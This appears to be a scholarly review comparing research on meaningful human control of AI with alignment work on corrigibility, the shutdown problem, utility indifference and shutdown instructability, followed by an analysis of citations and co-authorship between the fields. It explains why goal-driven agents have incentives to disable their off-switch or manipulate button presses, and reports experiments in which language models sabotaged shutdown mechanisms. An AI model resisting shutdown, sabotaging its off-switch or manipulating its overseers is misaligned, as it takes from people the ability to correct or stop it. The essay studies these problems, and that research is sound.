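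Builders may misunderstand what their own code does, which Yudkowsky called technical failure. He illustrated it with a possibly apocryphal story about US Army researchers whose neural network seemed to spot camouflaged tanks but had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's snow detector makes the same kind of error. They were thinking of a weapon sent somewhere unfamiliar, while Yudkowsky was more worried about a change in the machine itself. A program rewarded for making people smile might behave well while it is weak but fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces once it has far more power, when its programmers might be unable to correct it.

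Builders may also succeed in building the wrong thing, which Yudkowsky called philosophical failure. His example is a programmer who designs an AI to bring about communism, expecting that it will make people happy. Yudkowsky granted that the programmer could be morally faulted for trusting his own judgement too far, but he preferred a technical diagnosis: the programmer had fixed the means to happiness and given the AI no way to reconsider them in light of evidence. Yudkowsky wrote little about blame in the chapter, perhaps because nobody would be left to assign it if a mistake killed everyone.

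The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these worries in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the task the "control problem". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that he divided it into two principal-agent problems. In the first, which is familiar to economists, a sponsor wants an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes. In the second, a developer wants an AI to carry out the developer's wishes. The alignment literature grew out of the second problem, while questions about which person should answer for a harm fall under the first, if anywhere.

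Bostrom considered two kinds of solution, capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the system can do. Developers might isolate it from the outside world, restrict its information, arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating, or install tripwires that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. *Motivation selection method*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four ways to do this. Developers could specify the goals directly, keep them modest ("domesticity"), give the system a procedure for working out the right goals ("indirect normativity"), or start with a system that already has acceptable motives and make it more intelligent ("augmentation"). The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for the technology-ethics institute IEET, notes that on Bostrom's account, whichever kind developers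 use must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over people.

Some readers thought the danger was exaggerated. The reading-group guide quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who wanted more attention to simple ways of pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. It also quotes Kevin Kelly, who thought it highly improbable that engineers would ever build an AI that nobody could alter.

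### The shutdown problem

Kelly's objection assumes that somebody would have to make the machine resist alteration. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that resistance would follow from almost any goal. Yudkowsky, one of the paper's four authors, had used the same reasoning in 2006 to reassure readers that a friendly AI able to rewrite its own code need not become unfriendly. He wrote that he would not take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. By the same reasoning, if developers gave a machine the wrong goal, it would have a reason to keep them from correcting the mistake.

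Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing a task and 0 if someone switches it off first, and it estimates a 40 per cent chance of being switched off. If it leaves the off-switch alone, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Disabling the switch takes effort, which lowers its score by 1, but guarantees that it finishes the task, so its expected score is 9. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected score therefore disables the switch. It would do so without fearing death or being hostile to people, and even if it knew that its programmers had meant to give it another goal.

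Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. It should at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it should repair the button or at least tell them. It must also preserve their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents. To make the problem manageable, they then concentrated on the button and asked for a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every outcome, with five properties:

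1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to cause the press.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal task.

One obvious remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it keeps learning from people. This fails if the programmers badly define what it should learn. If they define it as the inner satisfaction of all humans, for instance, the agent might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more and still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them. Another obvious remedy is to penalize deception, but the agent would then have a reason to look for ways of misleading its programmers that fall outside the definition of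 deception. Soares and colleagues compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

Soares and colleagues came close to a judgement about responsibility when they wrote that programmers who build a system that searches for ways to harm them "have already done something wrong", even if the programmers believe the search will fail. They also thought that failing to produce corrigible agents would be enough reason to abandon a project. Sparrow had reached a similarly strict conclusion about autonomous weapons, but his reason was that nobody could be held responsible for the deaths. Soares and colleagues were concerned with whether anyone could still put things right, and they did not ask who should be held responsible if a developer went ahead anyway.

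### Paying an agent not to care

Utility indifference is meant to remove the agent's reason to care about the switch. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, unless it is indifferent to the explosion.

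In the example above, the designers could reward the agent for being switched off. If the reward is 20, the agent expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 from leaving the switch alone and 20 from provoking a shutdown, so it might do something harmful to make people switch it off. If the reward is exactly 10, the agent expects 10 whatever the overseers do, so it gains nothing by trying to influence whether it is switched off.

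A fixed payment soon becomes wrong, because the agent's prospects change as it acts. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a version that adjusts the payment to each action *a*. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its ordinary score, U_task. If somebody does, it receives a score for shutting down properly, U_stop, plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_task | no press, a] − E[U_stop | press, a]

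E stands for the expected value. The first term compensates the agent for what it would have earned by carrying on, and the second cancels what it expects to earn from shutting down. With this correction, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, but it won't sacrifice even a small amount of value merely to change the chance of a press. It chooses its earlier actions exactly as if it believed that nobody would ever press the button.

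That last property causes a problem. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, and writing it so that the machines stop on command would take slightly longer. Because the agent plans as if nobody will press the button, it has no reason to accept the delay, however bad it would be if the machines kept running after a shutdown. The agent fails the fourth requirement because it meets the fifth so exactly. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online explainer, likewise asks that an AI preserve the switch and its effect even if it can modify itself.

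In the other failure, the agent arranges for the button to be pressed whenever it gets bad news. Suppose it is about to watch a coin toss that is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching is 5. It could first build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the expected score without a press would rise to 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount when the arm does press the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, although this does not affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointment, so that people would press it.

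The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announcing the article in *New paper* (2014), called even this simple problem "wide-open". The article adds that shutting down is itself hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped at once, but if it dismantled the building first, parts of the agent would keep running for days.

One successor, Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016), makes the agent plan both for receiving the shutdown command and for not receiving it, while ignoring its own influence on which happens. The agent then has a reason to keep its machines stoppable. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) argues that this method still gives the agent no reason to keep its overseer properly informed.

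Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, focuses on the human's values instead of the off switch. The agent's task is to serve values that only the human knows, and it learns about them by watching what the human does. An attempt to switch it off is therefore evidence that it should stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such an agent has an incentive to follow the instructions of a human who gives optimal ones. Carey and Everitt note that it may ignore people who are less rational, or anyone if its initial assumptions about human values are wrong. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Andrew Garber and colleagues showed that even an agent assisting a perfectly rational human may sometimes avoid shutdown when each knows things that the other does not.

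### Christiano's assistant

By then the field was adopting the name "AI alignment", which MIRI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had introduced partly because "Friendly AI" made the whole problem sound like one of giving machines the right values. The new term soon had several meanings. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) chose a narrow one, under which an AI is aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". By the time of his interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he was calling this "intent alignment".

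Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant doing their best. An assistant who believes their employer likes apples, and buys some when the employer prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. Knowing more would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. An aligned AI would also try to judge when a question is worth interrupting someone to ask, and it could get that wrong too.

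The definition deliberately excludes Bostrom's capability controls, because confining an AI securely does not change its motives. It also excludes the question of what people ought to want. Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise" and thought "what H wants" was even harder to pin down than "trying". One cannot simply infer a system's motive from its training objective, either. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive success, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

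Other alignment researchers objected that the definition obscured urgent problems by treating them as failures of competence. A well-meaning AI might give people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or offer them persuasive bad arguments because they asked for arguments. Christiano accepted that such errors could happen, and his own list includes an aligned AI that accidentally builds an unaligned one. But he thought the problem of motive was more urgent and likely to need different techniques. His comparison of an aligned AI to a human assistant therefore doesn't extend to responsibility. When a human assistant makes a costly mistake, one can ask whether the assistant was careless or the employer should have checked, but Christiano's definition only classifies the mistake as a failure of competence.

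Christiano meant more by corrigibility than a working off-switch. In a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*, he described AI systems that would help him check whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about what it was doing and remain in effective control of his resources. He expected an agent that served its user's preferences to do these things because users want them done. He also thought a roughly corrigible system would help people repair its remaining faults, so developers might not have to get everything right at the start. Soares and colleagues wanted a proof that the incentive to resist had gone, whereas Christiano was willing to rely on the agent's general aim of being helpful. Under his approach, correction depends on the agent understanding, at least roughly, what its user wants.

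### Aligned with what?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, examined the other half of the phrase. He distinguished six things an AI might be aligned with. To illustrate them, suppose the manager tells the system handling her correspondence to send a stranger everything they need on a project.

1. Instructions: it does what she literally said, and sends the confidential file.
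2. Expressed intentions: it does what she meant, and sends only public material.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour suggests she prefers. If she has often been careless with attachments, it may be careless too.
4. Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and fully informed, for instance if she knew that the stranger worked for a competitor.
5. Interests or well-being: it does what is objectively best for her, whether or not she would choose it.
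6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this. It might protect a colleague named in the file even if disclosure would help the manager.

Each target on the list corrects some error in the one before, but the later targets give the system more room to override its user. Gabriel favoured the last and looked for principles that people with different moral outlooks could accept as fair. The Delft theorists faced a similar choice when they asked whose reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp's reading, under which a weapon may disobey a commander to spare a hospital, belongs near the bottom of Gabriel's list. Christiano's "what H wants" could mean anything from the second target to the fourth.

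Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) addressed responsibility more directly in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. They argued that designers bear some responsibility because every large technology makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, and designers can partly foresee these effects. They wrote that as AI systems take over decisions that people used to make, one must ask where responsibility for the results lies and how to keep the systems under "meaningful control". They mentioned one proposed answer, from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, that AI systems can themselves be moral agents, but their own argument does not depend on it. They also observed that most technical work on alignment models one person with one agent. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves out the vendor, the employer and the people who receive the emails.

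### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt defined human control in a way that can be tested on an agent's behaviour. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might talk a user out of ending the conversation, or accept the request to stop and then open a new window. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

Obedience means that the system always shuts down when asked: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Here H = 0 is the human's request and S = 0 means that the system, with any agents it has created, has shut down. The "do" means that this must hold whenever someone imposes the request, even in situations where the human would never have made it. Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information available, stopping would be better than letting the agent continue. The agent must ensure this. Caution means that the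 expected result of shutting down is never worse than a neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at zero. Without this condition, an agent could make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be too harmful.

They prove from these conditions that the agent's expected effect on the human is at least neutral. Whenever stopping would be better, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. In every other case, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as if it always shut down, and the caution condition guarantees that always shutting down is at least neutral.

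Carey and Everitt compare this with "shutdown alignment", under which an agent stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. A chatbot could achieve this perversely by manipulating the user's requests, working out what the user values and then doing the opposite of what the user says. As long as its guesses are right, the user comes to no harm. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the expected result would fall to −1, against 0 for shutting down. They prove that an agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as shutting down, after any such change in values that leaves the human vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The theorem gives a precise reason to want an agent that accepts correction as well as guessing correctly.

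The conditions are demanding, since vigilance must hold with certainty and requires constant supervision. The research leader who reads her secretary agent's mail on Friday would not qualify. Carey and Everitt also offer an algorithm that produces instructable agents, but it requires the human's true values as an input, and developers who had those could have the agent pursue them directly. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the human, or training that favours small and reversible effects. The definition also permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, provided the overall effect was good.

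Shutdown instructability is a property of an agent and a particular human together, much as tracking and tracing are properties of a whole arrangement of people and machines. Vigilance is a little like tracing, since both are conditions on a person, but someone who pressed stop every time would count as vigilant without understanding the system or accepting responsibility for anything. Carey and Everitt mention accountability once, when they discuss social effects and say that more controllable AI makes it easier to hold designers and users legally and morally accountable. They treat accountability as a benefit of control, whereas the Delft theory treats it as part of what control means.

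### Proofs and tests since 2024

Later theorists have mostly tried to change what the agent prefers. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would do useful work only as a means of being shut down. If it could escape its constraints, it would probably use that ability to shut itself down, which would warn its developers. The proposal conflicts with the third requirement of Soares and colleagues, because the system has a reason to manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this problem.

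Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. He proposes agents that have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one but still choose the better of two outcomes of equal length. Theorists in 2026 were still using the five requirements from 2015 to define corrigibility.

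Experimenters have begun to test how language models respond to an off-switch. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism despite instructions not to interfere. In some versions of the test, a model did so up to 97 per cent of the time.

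This resembles the agent that disables its switch to collect its 10 points, but that agent's score is fixed, while the models' behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Training that rewards finished tasks might explain the sabotage just as well as a stable goal would. The models dated from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about those in use at the end of 2026. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. This matters for responsibility, because a developer who put the instruction there without testing it would have trusted a control that often failed.

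## What the reference lists show

Researchers on the two sides have cited each other since at least 2015, and the sentences around the citations show how much each side took from the other. This section looks closely at five works. Three are about meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published the Delft theory in 2018, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) drew four design properties from it, and Abbink and colleagues introduced the research handbook in 2024. The other two are about alignment. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out an agenda that *AI Magazine* had first published in 2015, and Carey and Everitt defined shutdown instructability in 2023.

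| Work | Year | Works cited from the other side | Use made of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | 2018 | Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk | An example of a program that learned the wrong feature |
| | | The research priorities of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark | Support for a call to reflect on the ethics of weapons |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | 2022 | Gabriel on values and alignment | The source for "value alignment" as a design approach |
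| | | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A way for a machine to learn what people want |
| | | Armstrong and Mindermann on irrational agents | A limit of that method |
| Abbink and colleagues | 2024 | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | An example of engineering for controllable systems |
| | | Books by Bostrom and Russell on advanced AI | A nod to work on future systems, before a turn to present harm |
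| Russell and colleagues | 2015 | Heather Roff, three military lawyers and the UN's disarmament research institute | Sources on defining and maintaining human control of weapons |
| Carey and Everitt | 2023 | None | |

The table lists only two of the 84 references in the 2018 article and three of the 101 in the 2022 article.

### A tank story and a call for reflection

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention Yudkowsky once, among examples of machines that failed to track the relevant facts. In one example, the British Navy's Goalkeeper system mistook an incoming Argentine Exocet missile for a friendly one during the Falklands War because it recognised a type that allies used. The next example is Yudkowsky's story about tanks and cloudy skies. Their version makes the same point as his, though the program had to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones instead of finding camouflaged ones.

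After telling this story, Yudkowsky raised a greater worry, that a machine might behave well while it is weak and stop once it has more power. This bears directly on the tracking condition, which requires that a system "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to human reasons, because a demonstration today would not cover what the machine does once it has more options. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who were writing about drones and self-driving cars, used the story as an illustration but did not discuss this problem, which is the chapter's main argument.

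Their other citation supports its claim less closely. They write that the scientists, entrepreneurs and campaigners behind several initiatives on weapons agree that the ethics of designing and regulating these weapons needs systematic reflection, citing the agenda of Russell and colleagues. But weapons are only one of five topics in the agenda's part on law and ethics, which also covers privacy and the liability of car makers. Other parts deal with unemployment, software verification and computer security.

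Two passages in the agenda are closer to the subject of the Delft article. One raises the question of how "meaningful human control" over weapons should be defined, which the article answers. The other introduces corrigible systems, under the heading "Control". The article discusses neither passage, and none of its 84 references is a work on corrigibility.

### Value alignment as one tool among several

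By 2022 the Delft group was using alignment research for its technical content. The second of the four design properties requires people and AI systems to have compatible representations of each other. A self-driving car, for example, needs to represent a pedestrian's position and direction, and its designers must decide whether it should also represent the pedestrian's age, height and intentions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest several ways to make the system's representation of people more accurate, such as building in tested models of human behaviour or adding explicit symbols to what the system has learned. They then offer value alignment as an alternative, citing Gabriel's 2020 article.

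Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. They cite the cooperative version proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on why the inference can fail. People do not plan with perfect rationality, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want. Suppose an employer hires only graduates of one university. She may value what that university teaches, or she may want the best candidates and be bad at recognising them. A program cannot determine which from her hiring decisions alone. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept the criticism but think such methods could still help people and machines keep their representations aligned.

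This use of alignment research is much better informed than the tank story, since it includes a method and an objection to it, but it is narrow. Gabriel's article was mainly about what an AI system should be aligned with. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues face a version of that question when they explain how to define a system's moral operational design domain, the circumstances in which it ought to operate. There they recommend interviews, workshops and other methods for finding out what the people affected care about, but do not refer to Gabriel.

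The word "misalignment" also appears on the article's first page, where it means a clash between what AI systems do and human values or social norms. The four works cited there include an introduction to AI ethics and a survey of ethics guidelines. A third, by Steven Umbrello and Angelo De Bellis, applies value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, to intelligent agents. It appeared in the volume *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*. Umbrello also wrote one of the article's sources on meaningful human control, about smart homes, so at least one researcher had published both on that topic and in a volume on AI safety.

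### Two ways to lose the power to overrule

The third design property is where corrigibility would have been most useful to the Delft group. It requires that people have the ability and the authority to control a system, including some way to overrule it, correct its behaviour or give it new goals. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take their main principle from Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study how people and machines share control of vehicles. A person's ability to control a system should be at least as great as their authority over it, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility:

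ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A driver who has the right to take over but has stopped watching the road violates the first part of the rule.

In all of the Delft article's examples, something other than the machine's own aims limits human control. A car may have no steering wheel, warn the driver only at the last second, or leave her so little practice that her skills decline. A machine that disables its own off-switch, as Soares and colleagues feared, would reduce the operator's ability to control it without formally changing her authority or responsibility, which is the imbalance the rule is meant to prevent. The article does not discuss this case. One of its 101 references is by Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference as a remedy, but the cited paper is the one on inferring preferences.

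The handbook's introduction cites more alignment research but discusses it less. Abbink and colleagues give cooperative inverse reinforcement learning half a sentence, as an example of engineers' work on systems that people can understand and control. They cite it alongside a paper on shared control, in which a person and a machine steer together. The pairing is reasonable because both methods keep a person involved while the machine acts. But the brief mention omits that the machine is uncertain about its goal and therefore has a reason to let people stop it, which is the feature that matters most to alignment researchers.

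Later in the introduction, Abbink and colleagues complain that the media pay too much attention to scenarios in which AI becomes conscious and takes over. They grant that researchers on "superintelligent" systems have made relevant technical advances, and cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). They then turn to harm that has already happened, using the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car failed to brake in time and the operator failed to intervene. The trial found only the operator liable, although US safety investigators also named the company's poor safety culture as a key cause. Abbink and colleagues add that the state regulator arguably bore some responsibility.

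The Uber case supports their claim that problems of control and responsibility are not confined to the future. It does not show that present and future systems need separate theories, and they do not claim this. But because they cite the two books only as work on a "future challenge", readers have little reason to consult the books about a car or a hiring program.

### What the 2015 agenda meant by control

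Alignment researchers used the phrase "meaningful human control" before the Delft theory existed. Russell and colleagues divided research on reliable AI into four problems. Verification is about whether the builders built the system right, meaning that it meets its formal requirements, and validity is about whether they built the right system. In the paper's example of a validity problem, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Security is about interference by outsiders. Control, which Russell and colleagues summarize as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?", is about keeping "meaningful human control" once the system is running.

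They placed the difficulty of "aligning" an AI system's values with ours under validity. In this scheme, alignment and human control are separate problems within one programme, and people fall back on control when alignment has failed.

The agenda then discusses control twice, first in the near term and then in the long term. Russell and colleagues write that people may soon want to keep meaningful human control of vehicles and weapons, either by approving the machine's actions or by supervising it. They cite a 2014 report from the UN's disarmament research institute on the technical work this would take. They also suggest studying how a car should hand control back to its driver, a problem that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later used to develop the theory of tracking. For the long term, they warn that very capable systems may make meaningful human control harder to maintain, and so they turn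 to corrigible systems and the work of Soares and colleagues.

The agenda uses the same phrase for the debate on weapons and for the shutdown problem, but with different meanings. For weapons, the question is how "responsibility and liability remain associated with specific human actors" when an autonomous weapon joins a chain of command. For advanced AI, it is whether people can still change or stop the system. The agenda does not address how the two requirements are related.

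The wording on responsibility had changed since January 2015. An earlier draft by the same three authors, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), asked only how to integrate weapons into the chain of command so that responsibility and liability could "be distributed". The published wording is closer to the later tracing condition, which also leads back to a particular person. If responsibility is distributed among many people, each could have too little of it for anyone to be answerable.

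For the definition of meaningful human control over weapons, the agenda cites Heather Roff's chapter on responsibility and liability for lethal robots, her article on autonomous weapons in war, and an article by three lawyers, Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman, on adapting the law of armed conflict. These were sensible choices for 2015, since the first worked-out philosophical theory of the concept, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's article, did not appear until 2018.

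### Carey and Everitt's 41 references

By 2023 alignment researchers could have cited such a theory. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* lists 41 references, none of them on meaningful human control. It cites the agenda of Russell and colleagues as one of the research programmes that made corrigibility a goal. The Delft researchers had cited the same document for its coverage of weapons, the subject they already worked on.

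One of the 41 is about responsibility, a 2018 paper by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner that formally defines blameworthiness, intention and moral responsibility. Carey and Everitt cite it twice, both times for intention, and don't use the part on blame. They want to know whether an agent intends to influence the instructions it receives, and they note that a full definition of corrigibility would probably need a definition of intent, because Soares and colleagues required that an agent not "attempt" to deceive its programmers. Researchers at Delft used Yudkowsky's chapter in a similar way, taking from the other field a part they needed for their own problem.

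The absence of human control theory matters little for most of the paper, because a philosophical account of responsibility would add little to its definitions and proofs about an agent's incentives. It matters more where Carey and Everitt admit that shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. For this point they cite an earlier machine-learning paper on "absent supervision". Roorda's argument for control through careful deployment, from the debate on weapons, is a possible response to the same problem.

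Carey and Everitt also note that users may make harmful requests, so designers sometimes have to limit a user's control. They think control by some democratic process might be better, and cite an experiment in which an AI system designed rules for sharing resources. The Delft theorists had discussed a similar conflict in the case of the driver who wants to overtake on a bend. Carey and Everitt also say that more controllable AI makes it easier to hold designers and users accountable, but they cite nothing for this. They could have learned from Matthias's article, or almost anything written on responsibility gaps since, that control and accountability don't always go together.

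Gabriel and Ghazavi came closer to the literature on meaningful human control. Their sentence about keeping AI systems under "meaningful control" also has no citation, so readers would not learn from it that a theory existed. They cite Roff elsewhere, but for the observation that engineers tend to prefer versions of utilitarianism because a theory based on maximising something suits machines that maximise something.

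Alignment researchers treat human control as part of their own subject. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists controllability as one of alignment's four objectives, along with robustness, interpretability and ethicality. Half of its scheme is "backward alignment", gathering evidence about whether a system is aligned and governing it accordingly. Tracing would fit easily in that half, since it concerns what the people in charge know about a system.

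### Shared people, letters and ancestors

Some people in the two groups knew each other's work well, although the reference lists might suggest they were strangers. Roff, who wrote the 2016 briefing paper on meaningful human control with Richard Moyes, had commented on the research agenda. Russell and colleagues thank her for this, alongside Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others. A citation count would not include such comments, although comments on a draft can influence a work far more than a footnote does.

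The Future of Life Institute also connected the two subjects, since in 2015 it both promoted research on corrigible machines and adopted the weapons campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". Max Tegmark, the agenda's third author, was president of the institute, which supports research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The institute published two open letters that year. One, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, recommended the agenda and drew over 8,000 signatures. The other called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, its signatories included Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and 1,000 AI and robotics researchers.

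Stuart Russell is the most prominent person to have worked on both subjects. He heads the list of prominent signatories of the letter on research priorities, and the agenda he co-wrote treats the law of autonomous weapons and the shutdown problem as parts of one research programme. He also helped develop inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version. All three Delft works cite something he wrote or co-wrote, as do Carey and Everitt, and Gabriel and Ghazavi. But they cite him for different things: a call for reflection on weapons, a method for learning preferences, a book about advanced AI, and a list of research goals. None of them discusses the connection between weapons and corrigibility that the agenda suggested.

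Some Delft researchers have also written about alignment. The handbook's introduction cites *What values should an agent align with?*, a 2022 article by Enrico Liscio and colleagues. One of those colleagues, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, also led the article on the four design properties and co-edited the handbook.

The two literatures also share older sources. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that if we use machines whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". Gabriel and Ghazavi quote this as an early statement of the problem of value alignment, while Abbink and colleagues quote it as the essence of the problem of control. Both readings are fair, because Wiener was saying that the purpose has to be right when people can no longer interfere.

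The two fields share other sources too. Gabriel and Ghazavi recommend value-sensitive design, the method behind the Delft theory, as a way of bringing the views of affected people into technology. The 2015 agenda and the 2018 article both cite Peter Asaro's essay on whether a robot war could be just. The agenda and the 2022 article both cite a well-known model of how people supervise automation, by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues.

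The two fields therefore had some contact. They shared a phrase and some people, sponsors and sources. Delft researchers also borrowed a technical method and understood its limits. However, none of these works applies both theories to the same problem. The Delft researchers do not consider what happens to tracking or tracing when a system has an incentive to resist correction, and Carey and Everitt do not consider whether the human giving instructions understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

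### What citations can and cannot prove

A citation is weak evidence that anyone used or even read the cited work. For example, on the question of whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, the 2015 agenda cites an article by Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein from the *American Journal of International Law*. The January draft gives the full title, *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements*. The article is about bodies set up under environmental treaties, and was presumably included because of the words "autonomous" and "international law". The reference remained in the published version, so a count of citations from AI research to international law would have included it.

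Misspelled names can also hide citations. The 2018 article spells Yudkowsky "Yudowsky", and the handbook's introduction spells Russell "Russel", so a database that matches references by author could miss both. Such errors are common and do not show that the authors were unfamiliar with the work.

Missing citations are ambiguous in a different way. Authors may leave out a work because they don't know it, consider it irrelevant, or have absorbed its ideas without remembering the source. Gabriel and Ghazavi's phrase "meaningful control" may come from the weapons debate, or they may have arrived at it independently.

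The sample is also small and far from random. Jeroen van den Hoven is an author of all three works on meaningful human control, and they all come wholly or partly from Delft, so their reference lists provide little evidence of what lawyers, arms-control campaigners or military researchers read. There is even less evidence from alignment research. The agenda of Russell and colleagues predates the Delft theory, so Carey and Everitt's is the only alignment list in the table that could have included that theory and did not.

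## What large studies of the research communities show

Large studies do not depend on a few chosen reference lists, but their authors must define each field by rules that work for thousands of papers. No published study seems to have counted citations between research on meaningful human control and research on alignment, but two have examined the broader fields of AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety includes alignment, along with technical work on problems such as robustness and misuse. AI ethics covers bias, privacy, accountability and other social effects of AI, and most people would place meaningful human control there.

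### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used joint authorship to measure how far apart the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from computing conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics. That left 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. In a test, the ethics terms had wrongly matched 56 per cent of a set of unrelated papers. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model to check the main subject of each paper, which reduced the set to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people reviewed 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113, so the final selection is probably fairly accurate.

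Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. A paper that scored 1 was classed as pure safety, and one that scored 0 as pure ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, scored in between and were classed as mixed. Each author was scored the same way, using all of their papers together.

Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Network researchers measure it as the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose three safety researchers and three ethics researchers have five co-author links, with two within safety, two within ethics and one between the groups. Four of the five links stay within a group, so homophily is 80 per cent. Each group's own figure is lower because the link between the groups is included in both groups' totals. Three links involve a safety researcher and two of those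 stay within safety, so the figure for safety is 67 per cent.

Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1 per cent among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. In a network that linked papers sharing an author, homophily was 71.2 per cent. It was 46.5 per cent for safety papers, but random pairing would have produced only about 25 per cent given the mix of papers.

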